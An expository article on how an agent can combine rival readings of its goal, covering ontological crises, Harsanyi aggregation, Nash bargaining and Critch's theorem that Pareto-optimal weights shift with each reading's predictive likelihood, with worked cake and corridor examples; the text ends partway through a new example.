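# Combining rival readings of a goal over time: shifting weights and dynamic inconsistency

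## Rival readings of one goal, and the ideas needed to combine them

Decision theory represents an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world the agent can describe. The agent then picks the action whose possible results have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. This works as long as the agent's description of the world doesn't change. If the agent learns that the world has different parts from the ones its goal mentions, the goal has to be translated into the new description, and there may be more than one way to do that. Each candidate translation is a *reading* of the goal, a utility function that represents one account of what the goal means, sometimes with its own model of the world. An agent with several readings has to combine them into a single course of action, usually while it is still learning.

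Most of the theory for combining rival readings of a goal comes from welfare economics and bargaining theory, where the parties are people. Some of its assumptions hold better than others when the parties are readings instead.

### How one goal comes to have several readings

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects in its model of the world. In one example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not include atoms among its basic terms, the old utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis, and the agent must resolve it before it can plan.

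De Blanc's proposed remedy is a map, φ, from the states of the new model back to the states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. The map may be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a map in the other direction and measures how well each model can simulate the other. The test translates a new state into the old model, works out what an action would do there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts directly. The best pair of maps minimizes the total mismatch over all actions and sensor readings. The choice depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states.

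De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc thinks the right end is still the most plausible target, though with some stretching one could say the agent should stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. A simple computer search matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the goal was still the right end. It matched the new middle cell almost equally to the old second cell, with probability 0.503, and the old third cell, with probability 0.496.

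That near-tie comes from the corridor's symmetry. One possible map sends the middle cell wholly to the old second cell, and another sends it wholly to the old third. Swapping left and right leaves the corridor unchanged, so the two maps are mirror images and any score based only on structure must rate them equally. This is harmless for the original goal, because the middle cell is worth nothing under either map, but it can matter for other goals. Suppose the old utility function gave 1 to the third cell, 0.4 to the left end and 0 to the other two, and the agent now stands in the second of the five cells with one move left. It can finish at the left end or in the middle.

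| Last move | Middle counts as old second cell | Middle counts as old third cell |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to the left end | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right, to the middle cell | 0 | 1 |

These two readings, called here the second-cell reading and the third-cell reading, recommend opposite moves. De Blanc's probabilistic map combines them by adding them up with a weight of about one half each. It therefore values the middle cell at about one half and favours moving right. The weights come from a measure of structural fit, and it is far from obvious that structural fit should determine how much a reading counts.

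The same thing happens in engineering. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024), on carrying a robot's plan from one setting to another, gives an example of a translation that is technically valid but swaps left and right. The designers can catch such a mistake before the robot runs, but there may be nobody to catch it when an agent revises its own world model in the middle of a task.

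Not every goal is open to rival readings. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents whose models make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves when one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's. The first agent's variable must account for everything the separate observations have in common, and each observation alone must be enough to work it out. The other agent's variable need only meet the first condition. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium: any large chunk of the gas reveals it, and once it is known, the chunks carry no further information about one another. So de Blanc's temperature goal may be one of the safer ones, at least at equilibrium. Where the conditions fail, there is no such guarantee, and rival readings remain possible.

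Their result also shows that two models can have very different internal structures and still agree on everything the agent will observe. This matters because an agent may hold several readings in two quite different situations.

In one case, the readings have the same beliefs and differ only in utility. The corridor is an example, because both readings use the five-cell model. Both therefore assign the same probability to any given future observation, so nothing the agent sees can make one a better forecaster than the other.

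In the other case, each reading comes with its own model. Suppose the agent still believes the corridor has four cells, and it has taken three steps right from the left end without reaching the right end. There may be a fifth cell, or there may be only four and the floor is slippery, so that each step fails one time in five. The old goal has to be translated for the longer corridor but not for the slippery one. The two readings predict different observations, so the agent will find out which predicted better.

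### Policies, evidence and consistency

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a formal setting that covers both situations, in which one agent acts on behalf of several people, its principals. Each principal has a utility function and a model of how hidden states change and produce observations. The models must have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of time steps, but their hidden states can differ. De Blanc's corridor models have the same form, with the agent's movements and sensors held fixed while the states behind them change. The same mathematics therefore applies when readings replace the principals.

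A *policy* is a plan that specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations, such as "step right until the sensor shows an end, then turn back". The *expected utility* of a policy under a reading is the average utility that the reading assigns to the policy's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that ends in the middle cell with probability 0.9, and otherwise at the left end, has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 under the third-cell reading.

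A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better by one reading without doing worse by another. Both moves in the table are Pareto-optimal, but sitting out the last move in the second cell is not, because it is worth 0 under both readings. In Critch and Russell's definition, each party's expected utility is computed from that party's own beliefs, which makes no difference when the parties share beliefs but matters a great deal when they have separate models.

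Judgements made before a piece of evidence arrives are *ex ante*, and judgements made after it are *ex post*. An umbrella can be worth carrying ex ante but a nuisance ex post. *Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for getting from one to the other. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, which is the probability of the agent's observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the slippery corridor, three steps in a row succeed with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the likelihood of not having reached the end is 0.488 under that model and 1 under the five-cell model. An agent that began by thinking the two models equally probable should now give the five-cell model a probability of 1/(1 + 0.488), or about 0.67. This updates the agent's beliefs about which model is true, but whether it should also change the weight given to a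 reading of the goal is a separate question.

The last of these ideas is *dynamic consistency*. *Dynamic consistency for stochastic optimal control problems* defines it as the property that strategies optimal for the original problem remain optimal for all later ones. For example, a traveller who plans to turn back if the bridge is closed is dynamically consistent if, on finding it closed, they still think turning back is best.

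An agent with one utility function and one set of beliefs gets this property for free if it maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Hold its earlier actions fixed and let o stand for what it may observe next. The expected utility of a policy π then splits into separate pieces:

E[U; π] = Σₒ P(o) · E[U | o; π]

The policy's response to an observation affects only that observation's piece of the total. The best overall policy therefore contains the best response to each observation that might occur. The factor P(o) rescales a piece without changing which response is best. When the observation comes, the agent ranks its remaining options as it did in advance. Critch and Russell use this fact, known as Bellman's principle of optimality, in their proof. It depends on the total being a sum, and some ways of combining readings don't produce one.

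### Harsanyi's theorem: fixed weights under shared beliefs

The best-known argument for adding the parties up goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The setting is a group of individuals and an observer who ranks options on behalf of the whole group. The options are lotteries, that is, outcomes with stated probabilities that everybody accepts. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the assumptions. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which means that some utility function ranks the lotteries by expected utility. The observer's preferences satisfy the same axioms. And the observer follows the individuals wherever they are unanimous: if all are indifferent so is the observer, and if at least one prefers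 an option and nobody objects, the observer prefers it too. The observer's utility function must then have the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

with every weight a positive constant.

Here, the readings are the individuals and the agent is the observer. Each reading already has the form of a utility function, so the first assumption holds automatically. The other two place substantive requirements on the agent. In the corridor, the theorem permits the agent to move either way. If the weights add up to one, the agent moves right when the weight of the third-cell reading is above 0.4 and left when it is below.

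The theorem does not supply that number. The weights need not be equal and, as Mongin and Pivato point out, they need not be unique. They also depend on the units. Doubling every number in a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, but its weight must be halved to keep the sum the same. Economists have long argued over whether such a sum measures welfare. That dispute mostly does not apply to readings, which have no welfare, but the problem of units does. The two corridor readings take their scale from one old utility function, which gives a natural starting point, but readings the agent gets in other ways may have no common scale.

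The weights have a geometric explanation. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its expected utility under one reading on the horizontal axis and under the other on the vertical. The agent can choose between policies at random, so the points fill a convex shape, one without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge, and a straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that the whole shape is on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the weights. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a weighted sum of expected utilities, and this part of their argument allows the parties to have different beliefs. If the parties share the same beliefs, the agent can also keep using the same weights after every observation.

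Harsanyi's result does not hold without shared beliefs. Mongin and Pivato describe the case in which each individual has personal probabilities, as people do when betting on a horse race. Suppose two individuals have different utility functions but rank at least one pair of options alike. If an observer must respect their unanimous preferences while having a single probability distribution and a single utility function over the same outcomes, the two individuals must have identical probabilities. Readings with separate models do not meet that condition, so the theorem does not justify an agent in using fixed weights for them.

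### The Nash bargaining solution and the weights inside it

Harsanyi's weights have to come from somewhere. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose a compromise without setting them in advance. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating and asked what each should expect to get. The *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂) is what they get if they strike no bargain. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the available option that maximises the product of their gains,

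(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among options that leave neither party worse off than at the disagreement point.

Nash assumed that the parties can agree to a lottery over bargains, and showed that only the product rule then meets four conditions. The solution must not be an option that both parties could improve on. If the parties would settle on an option from a large set, they must still settle on it when other options are removed. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. The units and zero point of each utility function are a matter of convention, so changing them must not change the outcome.

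The rule is attractive for an agent with rival readings of its goal because the condition about units removes the need for a common scale. The disagreement point is harder to transfer. Two traders who fail to agree keep their own goods, but rival readings of a goal have no such default outcome. Somebody has to stipulate one, such as doing nothing or picking a reading at random, and the solution generally depends on that choice.

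Although Nash's rule multiplies, near its optimum it behaves like a weighted sum. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gains at the solution, and consider a small change of plan that alters them by Δ₁ and Δ₂. To a first approximation the product changes by g₂Δ₁ + g₁Δ₂. Dividing by g₁g₂, which is positive, gives

Δ₁/g₁ + Δ₂/g₂

This is the change in a weighted sum whose weights are 1/g₁ and 1/g₂. At a smooth optimum it is zero for small moves along the frontier, and because the set of options is convex, no option further away has a higher weighted sum than the solution. Nash's own proof shows the same fact in another form, by rescaling both utilities so that the solution is at (1, 1) and then showing that no option has a total above 2. In *The Nash bargaining solution*, Rachmilevitch (2023) gives the version for dividing a pie, in which marginal utility divided by utility is the same for both parties at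 the solution.

Nash's barter example illustrates the weights. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The plain total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. With weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack, the weighted total would also fall, from 2 to about 1.97. Jack's weight is larger because he gains less from the trade.

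If disagreement in the corridor means that the agent skips its last move, which is worth 0 under both readings, the Nash solution is a lottery that moves left with probability 5/6 and right with probability 1/6. The expected gain is 1/3 under the second-cell reading and 1/2 under the third-cell reading, so the implied weights are 3 and 2. Scaled to add up to one, they are 0.6 and 0.4, the weights at which a weighted sum values the two moves equally. The weights alone would therefore leave the agent indifferent, and the lottery's probabilities come from maximizing the product of the two expected gains.

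In Harsanyi's formula the weights can be set beforehand and the gains follow from them, whereas Nash's determines both together, so anything that changes what each reading stands to gain also changes the weights. Evidence often does this by altering probabilities and closing off options. This raises two questions for an agent that learns as it acts. What should happen to the weights when some readings come with models that predicted the evidence better than others? And should a fair bargain made before the evidence arrived still stand if a new one would come out differently?

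## Why the best joint policy favours the reading that predicts better

When each reading has its own model, a Pareto-optimal policy generally requires the agent to multiply each reading's weight by the likelihood of the agent's observations under that reading's model. The reading whose model predicts better therefore gains influence over what the agent does. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved this for a machine that acts for two people, and Critch and Russell gave a second version of the proof. The economist Takashi Hayashi independently derived the same formula. The proof uses only the two people's utility functions and probabilities, so it also applies to readings, provided that it makes sense to judge each reading by its own model.

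### A bet over a cake

In Critch's example, a robot can give a whole cake to Alice or Bob, or cut it in half and give them each a piece. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of looking red and a 10% chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse. The robot will see the colour before it decides.

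If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. This policy is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 to Alice by her beliefs, and 27 to Bob by his. Both prefer it to sharing, so in effect they bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's be 1 − r. Giving the whole cake to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it in half scores 20 whatever r is.

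| Alice's weight | What the robot does, for either colour | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but that isn't enough to reproduce the bet. At 1/3 the tie is between cutting the cake in half and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half and her expected utility is at most 20. At 2/3 the same is true of Bob. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would.

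The bet becomes possible once the weights depend on the colour. Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and each weight is multiplied by the probability that its owner gave to the colour the robot sees. After red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9:1. The table shows that Alice gets the whole cake when her weight is more than twice Bob's, so she gets it after red, and Bob gets it after green. Any starting ratio between 2:9 and 9:2 leads to the same bet.

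### The theorem and its proof

In the general setting, each principal's model and utility function form a separate *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. The problems share their actions, observations and number of steps, so one policy can be used in both. Principal j's utility function, Uⱼ, applies to complete sequences of states and doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for each step. The agent remembers everything it has seen and done.

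The principals also know the policy and one another's beliefs. This is a strong assumption. If Alice learned that Bob was 90% sure of green, she might suspect that he had seen the cake and find the bet much less appealing. Critch assumes that each has already had the chance to learn from the other's view and that they still disagree.

Because readings don't learn from one another, the assumption for them is instead that the agent goes on evaluating each reading by that reading's own model, even though it can compare the models. If the agent merges the models into a single set of beliefs and evaluates every reading by those, Harsanyi's setting applies again and the weights should stay fixed. The choice between these approaches matters a good deal, and the theorem doesn't settle which one an agent ought to take.

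The proof begins with the geometric argument for weighted sums, which doesn't need shared beliefs. Since the agent can choose between policies at random, the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex shape, and every Pareto-optimal policy π maximises

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights that are not negative and add up to one. Here E₁ and E₂ are averages taken with principal 1's and principal 2's probabilities. Conversely, a policy that maximises this sum is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive. With a weight of zero, the agent might pass up an improvement for the neglected party that costs the other nothing.

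Critch then rewrites the sum as the expected utility of one imaginary problem. Before the first step, somebody tosses a coin that the agent never sees, which comes up 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂. If it comes up 1, the world follows principal 1's model and the agent's payoff is U₁. If it comes up 2, the world follows principal 2's model and the payoff is U₂. The agent's expected payoff from any policy equals the weighted sum above, so the policies that maximise the sum are the optimal policies for the coin problem. The coin problem has a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, so an agent can solve it as an ordinary decision problem.

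By Bellman's principle, the agent can look for its best action after each history separately. Let h be a history of observations and actions, and let Lⱼ(h) be the likelihood that principal j's model gives to those observations if the agent takes those actions. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that the coin came up j is

P(coin = j | h) = wⱼLⱼ(h) / (w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h))

The expected payoff of a next action α is the average of the two principals' expected utilities, with these probabilities as the weights. The denominator is the same for every action, so it has no effect on the choice and the agent can drop it. What remains is the theorem. A Pareto-optimal agent with history h chooses α to maximise

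w₁L₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂L₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h, α]

and expects to choose its later actions by the same rule. The result extends to any number of principals.

The expected utilities in this formula come from each principal's own model, updated on the history. Each principal's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the likelihood of the observations under their model. The likelihood of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the agent can adjust the weights one observation at a time. The agent's own actions do not count as evidence, because they come from a policy that everyone knows and are equally probable under either model.

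The coin is only a device used in the proof. Nobody has to believe that a hidden fact determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct, although Critch remarks that such updating might feel from the inside like finding the answer to a moral question. More plainly, the policy can be read as settling bets between the parties about what the agent will observe. If both parties would accept a further bet that the agent could carry out, the policy isn't yet Pareto-optimal.

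Harsanyi's fixed weights follow as a special case when the principals have the same beliefs. L₁(h) and L₂(h) are then equal after every history, so the agent can divide both terms by this common factor, leaving w₁ and w₂ at their starting values. For the weights alone to stay fixed, it is enough that the models give the same probabilities to everything the agent can observe.

In the slippery corridor, the agent's observations had a likelihood of 1 under the five-cell model and 0.488 under the slippery one. The theorem implies that two readings that began with equal weights should now have weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The agent's probabilities for the two models have the same values, but the weights determine how much each utility function counts.

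In the coin problem, an agent that doesn't know how the coin came up can gain by finding out, so it may seek information that would be useless to either party alone. In the cake example, Alice and Bob expect 20 each if the robot can't see the colour and 27 each if it can. Each would give up to 7 units of utility to let the robot look, though neither cares about the colour. An agent with rival readings could likewise use resources to test the readings' models against each other, even if no single reading gives it a reason to.

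### How quickly the weights change the decision

A change in the weights doesn't always change what the agent does. Suppose the robot sees a series of independent red or green signals before it divides the cake. Alice thinks each signal has a 60% chance of being red, and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. Each red signal multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. If the weights start equal, one signal makes the ratio 1.5 in favour of Alice or Bob. Getting the whole cake takes a ratio of 2:1, so the robot still cuts the cake in half. When one colour leads by two signals, the ratio is 1.5² = 2.25, and the robot gives the whole cake to the person who thought that colour was more likely.

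The expected utilities confirm this. With one signal, giving the whole cake to Alice on red or to Bob on green would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each party, less than the 20 from sharing. With two signals, the robot can give Alice the cake after two reds, give it to Bob after two greens, and otherwise cut it in half. By her own beliefs, Alice expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, and by symmetry so does Bob. The gain over sharing is only 0.4, but a Pareto-optimal policy with equal starting weights has to take it.

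Over many steps the effect becomes very large. Suppose that the observations are independent, that observation o has true probability p(o), and that the two models give it q₁(o) and q₂(o). Each observation adds log(q₁(o)/q₂(o)) to the logarithm of the weight ratio. On average, the amount added per step is

D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁), where D(p‖q) = Σₒ p(o) log(p(o)/q(o))

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when the two agree. By the law of large numbers, the average change per step converges to this difference, so the log ratio grows in proportion to the number of steps and the ratio itself grows exponentially.

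If red signals come up 60% of the time, Alice's model has a divergence of zero and Bob's has a divergence of 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.081. After 100 steps with 60 reds and 40 greens, the ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300:1. This figure varies a lot: about three times in four, the number of reds is between 55 and 65, and the ratio is between 58:1 and 190,000:1. Starting weights mostly affect how long the process takes. Alice would typically overcome a starting disadvantage of 1,000 to 1 in about 85 steps.

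The weights can shift towards the model that predicts better even when both models are wrong. If the true rate of red is 52%, Alice's model is off by 8 percentage points and Bob's by 12. After 1,000 steps, red typically leads by 40 signals, which gives a ratio of about 11 million to one in Alice's favour, although roughly one time in ten Bob is still ahead. The average of their forecasts, 50%, would have been closer to the truth than either, but the weights still move towards Alice's 60/40 model. In the long run the agent acts on the less wrong of the models it started with, and shifting the weights doesn't produce a better one.

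Even when the weights favour the more accurate reading by 3,300:1, the less accurate one can still determine a choice if the stakes are more than 3,300 times as large under that reading, on the common scale set by the starting weights. The stakes in the cake example are too even for this to happen, but two readings of a goal might have less even stakes, particularly if one gives enormous value to some rare outcome.

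### The FrozenLake experiment

A year later, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) ran the first software test of the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They adapted FrozenLake, a small grid world that researchers use to try out learning methods. An agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal and always observes its position. In the adapted version, Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy for the hidden-coin problem with point-based value iteration, an approximate method that works from a sample of possible belief states, here 331.

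They first ran the policy in a world where every move succeeds. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned down towards goal 1. Under principal 2's model, eight straight successes have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so by then principal 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to principal 2's. They then ran the policy on slippery ice, where the agent's first move failed. Under principal 1's model, a failed move has a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

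Desai and colleagues also wanted to know how the outcome would look to the losing principal, who might stop cooperating after no longer expecting anything from the agent. For each position along the way, they ran 100 simulations in that principal's model and averaged the reward. In the first run, principal 2 had good prospects until frame 9, when the agent turned away and the expected reward fell sharply. In the second, principal 1's prospects disappeared at the first slip.

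These two runs in one small grid mainly confirm that an approximately computed policy behaves as the mathematics implies. They don't show whether real principals would accept the result. When the parties are readings held by one agent, none of them can leave the agreement, but the agent can change its policy.

The second run shows a practical risk. A weight that has reached zero can never recover, so one surprising observation can permanently eliminate a reading whose model is overconfident. If principal 1 had allowed even a 1% chance of a failed move, the first slip would have cut the weight ratio by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it. An agent that attaches models to its readings should avoid probabilities of exactly zero.

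### Better information and different time horizons

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, raises a more basic concern, that the bargain in Desai, Critch and Russell's framework is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals. Suppose the robot knows that the cake is equally likely to be red or green. It can then calculate that the bet has an expected value of 15 for each party, while sharing would give each of them 20. It still carries out the bet, because Pareto-optimality in the theorem depends on what Alice and Bob believe. Pitis suggests focusing on unifying the probabilities.

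This objection may carry more weight for readings than for people. A robot that serves Alice and Bob might have no view of its own about the colour, and it might owe them some deference. An agent with several readings has all their models and all the evidence, so it is hard to see why the agent should defer to a model it has good reason to think is wrong.

Pitis also found that fixed weights can fail even when everyone has the same beliefs, if the objectives discount the future at different rates. In the example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by a tenth. Judged from today, the best plan is to play once and work from then on, which is worth 3.20 in total, against 3.00 for working every day. But if the agent replans each morning with the same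 weights, it plays every day, for a total of 1.00.

The remedy has the same form as weight shifting. An agent that sticks to the original sum multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 each day and the weight of work by 0.9. On the second day, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works. Pitis proved that an aggregate with fixed weights, expected utility and dynamic consistency must have the same discount factor as every objective, which is impossible if the objectives' discount factors differ. Pitis's solution lets the agent's rewards depend on its history, with one extra parameter for each objective. Differences in belief and in patience both require the agent to keep a running record of the weights.

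### The same pattern in markets

Economists studied groups with differing beliefs long before Critch did. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, examined how a syndicate, a group of people who share the proceeds of a risky venture, should pay out money over time. In a special case he solved, the group acts like a single person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. The imaginary agent in the hidden-coin problem is a similar composite. Wilson took the subject further in *The theory of syndicates* (1968). Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected its main result by showing that when beliefs differ, linear sharing contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist.

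The closest parallel comes from research on whether markets reward accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the condition that every Pareto-optimal division of goods among traders must meet. For each trader i, after each history h of t steps, the product

λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ(h) · uᵢ′(cᵢ)

has to be the same. Here λᵢ is the trader's starting weight, βᵢ is a discount factor that measures patience, pᵢ(h) is the probability that the trader gave to the history, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the trader's marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. The starting weight and the likelihood have the same roles as in Critch's theorem. If one trader's beliefs gave the history a higher probability than another's, and they are otherwise alike, the better forecaster must have the lower marginal utility, and therefore consumes more.

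The long-run rate carries over too. When each step is independent, a trader's prospects depend on what Blume and Easley call the survival index, which is log βᵢ minus the divergence of the trader's model from the truth. If a trader's index is below the highest, their consumption tends to zero. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities for the traders' models would.

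Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy with bounded resources. In such an economy, survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on traders' attitudes to risk.

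These results fail under some conditions, such as unequal patience, and the failures have counterparts for readings. Suppose one trader has the correct 60/40 beliefs and a discount factor of 0.90, while another has 40/60 beliefs and a discount factor of 0.99. Their survival indices are about −0.105 and −0.091, so the second trader takes over despite having the wrong beliefs. A reading that places more value on the distant future could gain ground in the same way.

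The result can also fail when resources grow or shrink without limit, because the shape of each utility function then affects who survives. For an agent with several readings, the equivalent would be stakes that grow under one reading as fast as that reading's weight declines.

Markets can also be incomplete, meaning that traders can't make some of the bets they want to. Blume and Easley's survey describes two traders who invest in the same asset. One correctly expects a return of 2 for each unit invested, and the other expects 3. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls towards zero, because no available security lets the accurate trader bet against the optimist. This doesn't contradict Critch's theorem, since outcomes in incomplete markets need not be Pareto-optimal, but it shows how much the theorem relies on a policy that can respond to every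 observation. An agent with limited memory or a restricted set of policies might be unable to settle the bets that weight shifting requires.

If two equally patient traders have models that are equally far from the truth, neither vanishes. Their shares of wealth fluctuate forever, and each repeatedly holds almost everything. The same would happen to two readings with 60/40 and 40/60 models if the true rate were 50%. The log ratio of their weights would be a random walk with no drift, and an agent that had to divide a cake every day would give all of it to one party for a long period, then all of it to the other.

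*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the related point that a market which selects the most accurate trader loses any accuracy it could have gained by balancing the traders' opposite biases. The same loss can occur with readings, as the case with a true rate of 52% shows.

### Starting weights, fallback options and honest reports

Critch states that Pareto-optimality is not enough to define a good agreement. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, because any change in Bob's favour would leave Alice worse off. The theorem describes how the weights move but not where they should start, so the starting weights have to come from elsewhere, such as Nash's bargaining rule. Even then, the weights may not determine the policy, because several options can tie under the same weights, as left and right did in the corridor. Critch suggests breaking such ties with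 small adjustments to the utility functions.

The theorem also leaves out what each party could get without an agreement. Suppose the starting weights favour Alice by 9 to 1. If the cake is red, the ratio rises to 81:1 and she gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio falls to 1:1 and they share. Bob is 90% sure the cake is green, so he expects a utility of 0.9 × 20 = 18. If he could get half a cake somewhere else, worth 20 to him, he would do better to refuse, even though the policy is Pareto-optimal. When the parties are readings of a goal, somebody has to stipulate what each would get without an agreement (the disagreement point), because the theorem doesn't specify it.

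Critch lists the exchange of information as another open problem. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she may want to trade some of her weight for what he knows, and the theorem includes no procedure for this. This problem mostly doesn't arise for rival readings of a goal, because a single agent makes all the observations. Critch's setting also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which excludes cases where others can copy or simulate the agent.

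Finally, the parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Suppose that Alice gives red a probability of 60%, Bob still gives it 10%, and their starting weights are equal. If Alice reports this, a green cake brings the ratio to 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 in Bob's favour and he gets all of it, so her expected utility is 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she claims to think the colours equally likely, the ratio after green is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and they share the cake. A red cake still goes to her, so her expected utility rises to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

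A designer or a learning process has to supply each reading's model, so the weights can be skewed even though readings make no reports that could be false. A designer who wanted one reading to prevail could give it a better forecasting model, and weight would shift towards it. The same could happen by accident if the agent's learning process produced a detailed model for one reading and a crude one for another. The first reading would gain weight only because more work had gone into its model.

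## Whether good prediction is evidence about what the goal means

Weight shifting would be easier to accept if a reading's accurate forecasts were evidence that it was the correct reading of the goal. Critch interprets the shift in two ways, as settling a bet or as learning what ought to be done. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, but they have different consequences when the parties are readings of one goal.

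### A bet, or a discovery

To illustrate the betting interpretation, Critch imagines that Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. While they negotiate over a machine that will serve them both, Alice can ask for her values to have priority if the Horsemen arrive, and offer Bob priority if they don't. Both expect to gain from this deal. If the Horsemen do arrive, Alice gains influence over the machine because she won the bet, which doesn't show that her values were better than Bob's.

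Under the learning interpretation, the hidden coin in the proof represents a real but unseen fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is right to pursue. The starting weights are the agent's probabilities for this fact, so evidence for Alice's model is also evidence for her values.

Critch finds this interpretation "a bit unnatural" and notes that many would call it a type error to mix "is" and "ought" this way. In programming, a type error means using one kind of thing where another is required, such as adding a number to a word. Here, the hidden variable determines both how the world works, which is a question of fact, and what to pursue, which is a question of value.

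The charge of a type error is less serious for readings of a goal. What a designer meant by "the third cell" is a fact about the designer, so there can be evidence about it, and an agent can sensibly assign a probability to each reading. If nobody ever had an intention that covered the new situation, there may be no such fact to learn, and the weights can only express a compromise. Even if there is such a fact, the agent needs a reason to think that an observation favouring a model of the world also favours a reading of the goal.

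### When model and reading are tied

Suppose somebody tells a robot to keep a cake for the guest, and the robot doesn't know whether the guest is Alice or Bob. The instruction then has two readings. As in Critch's cake example, a whole cake for the right person is worth 30, half a cake is worth 20 and no cake is worth 0. The robot also has two models of where the cake came from. The North bakery colours nine cakes in ten red, and the South bakery colours one in ten red and the rest green. At the start, the robot thinks the two bakeries are equally likely, and so are the two guests.

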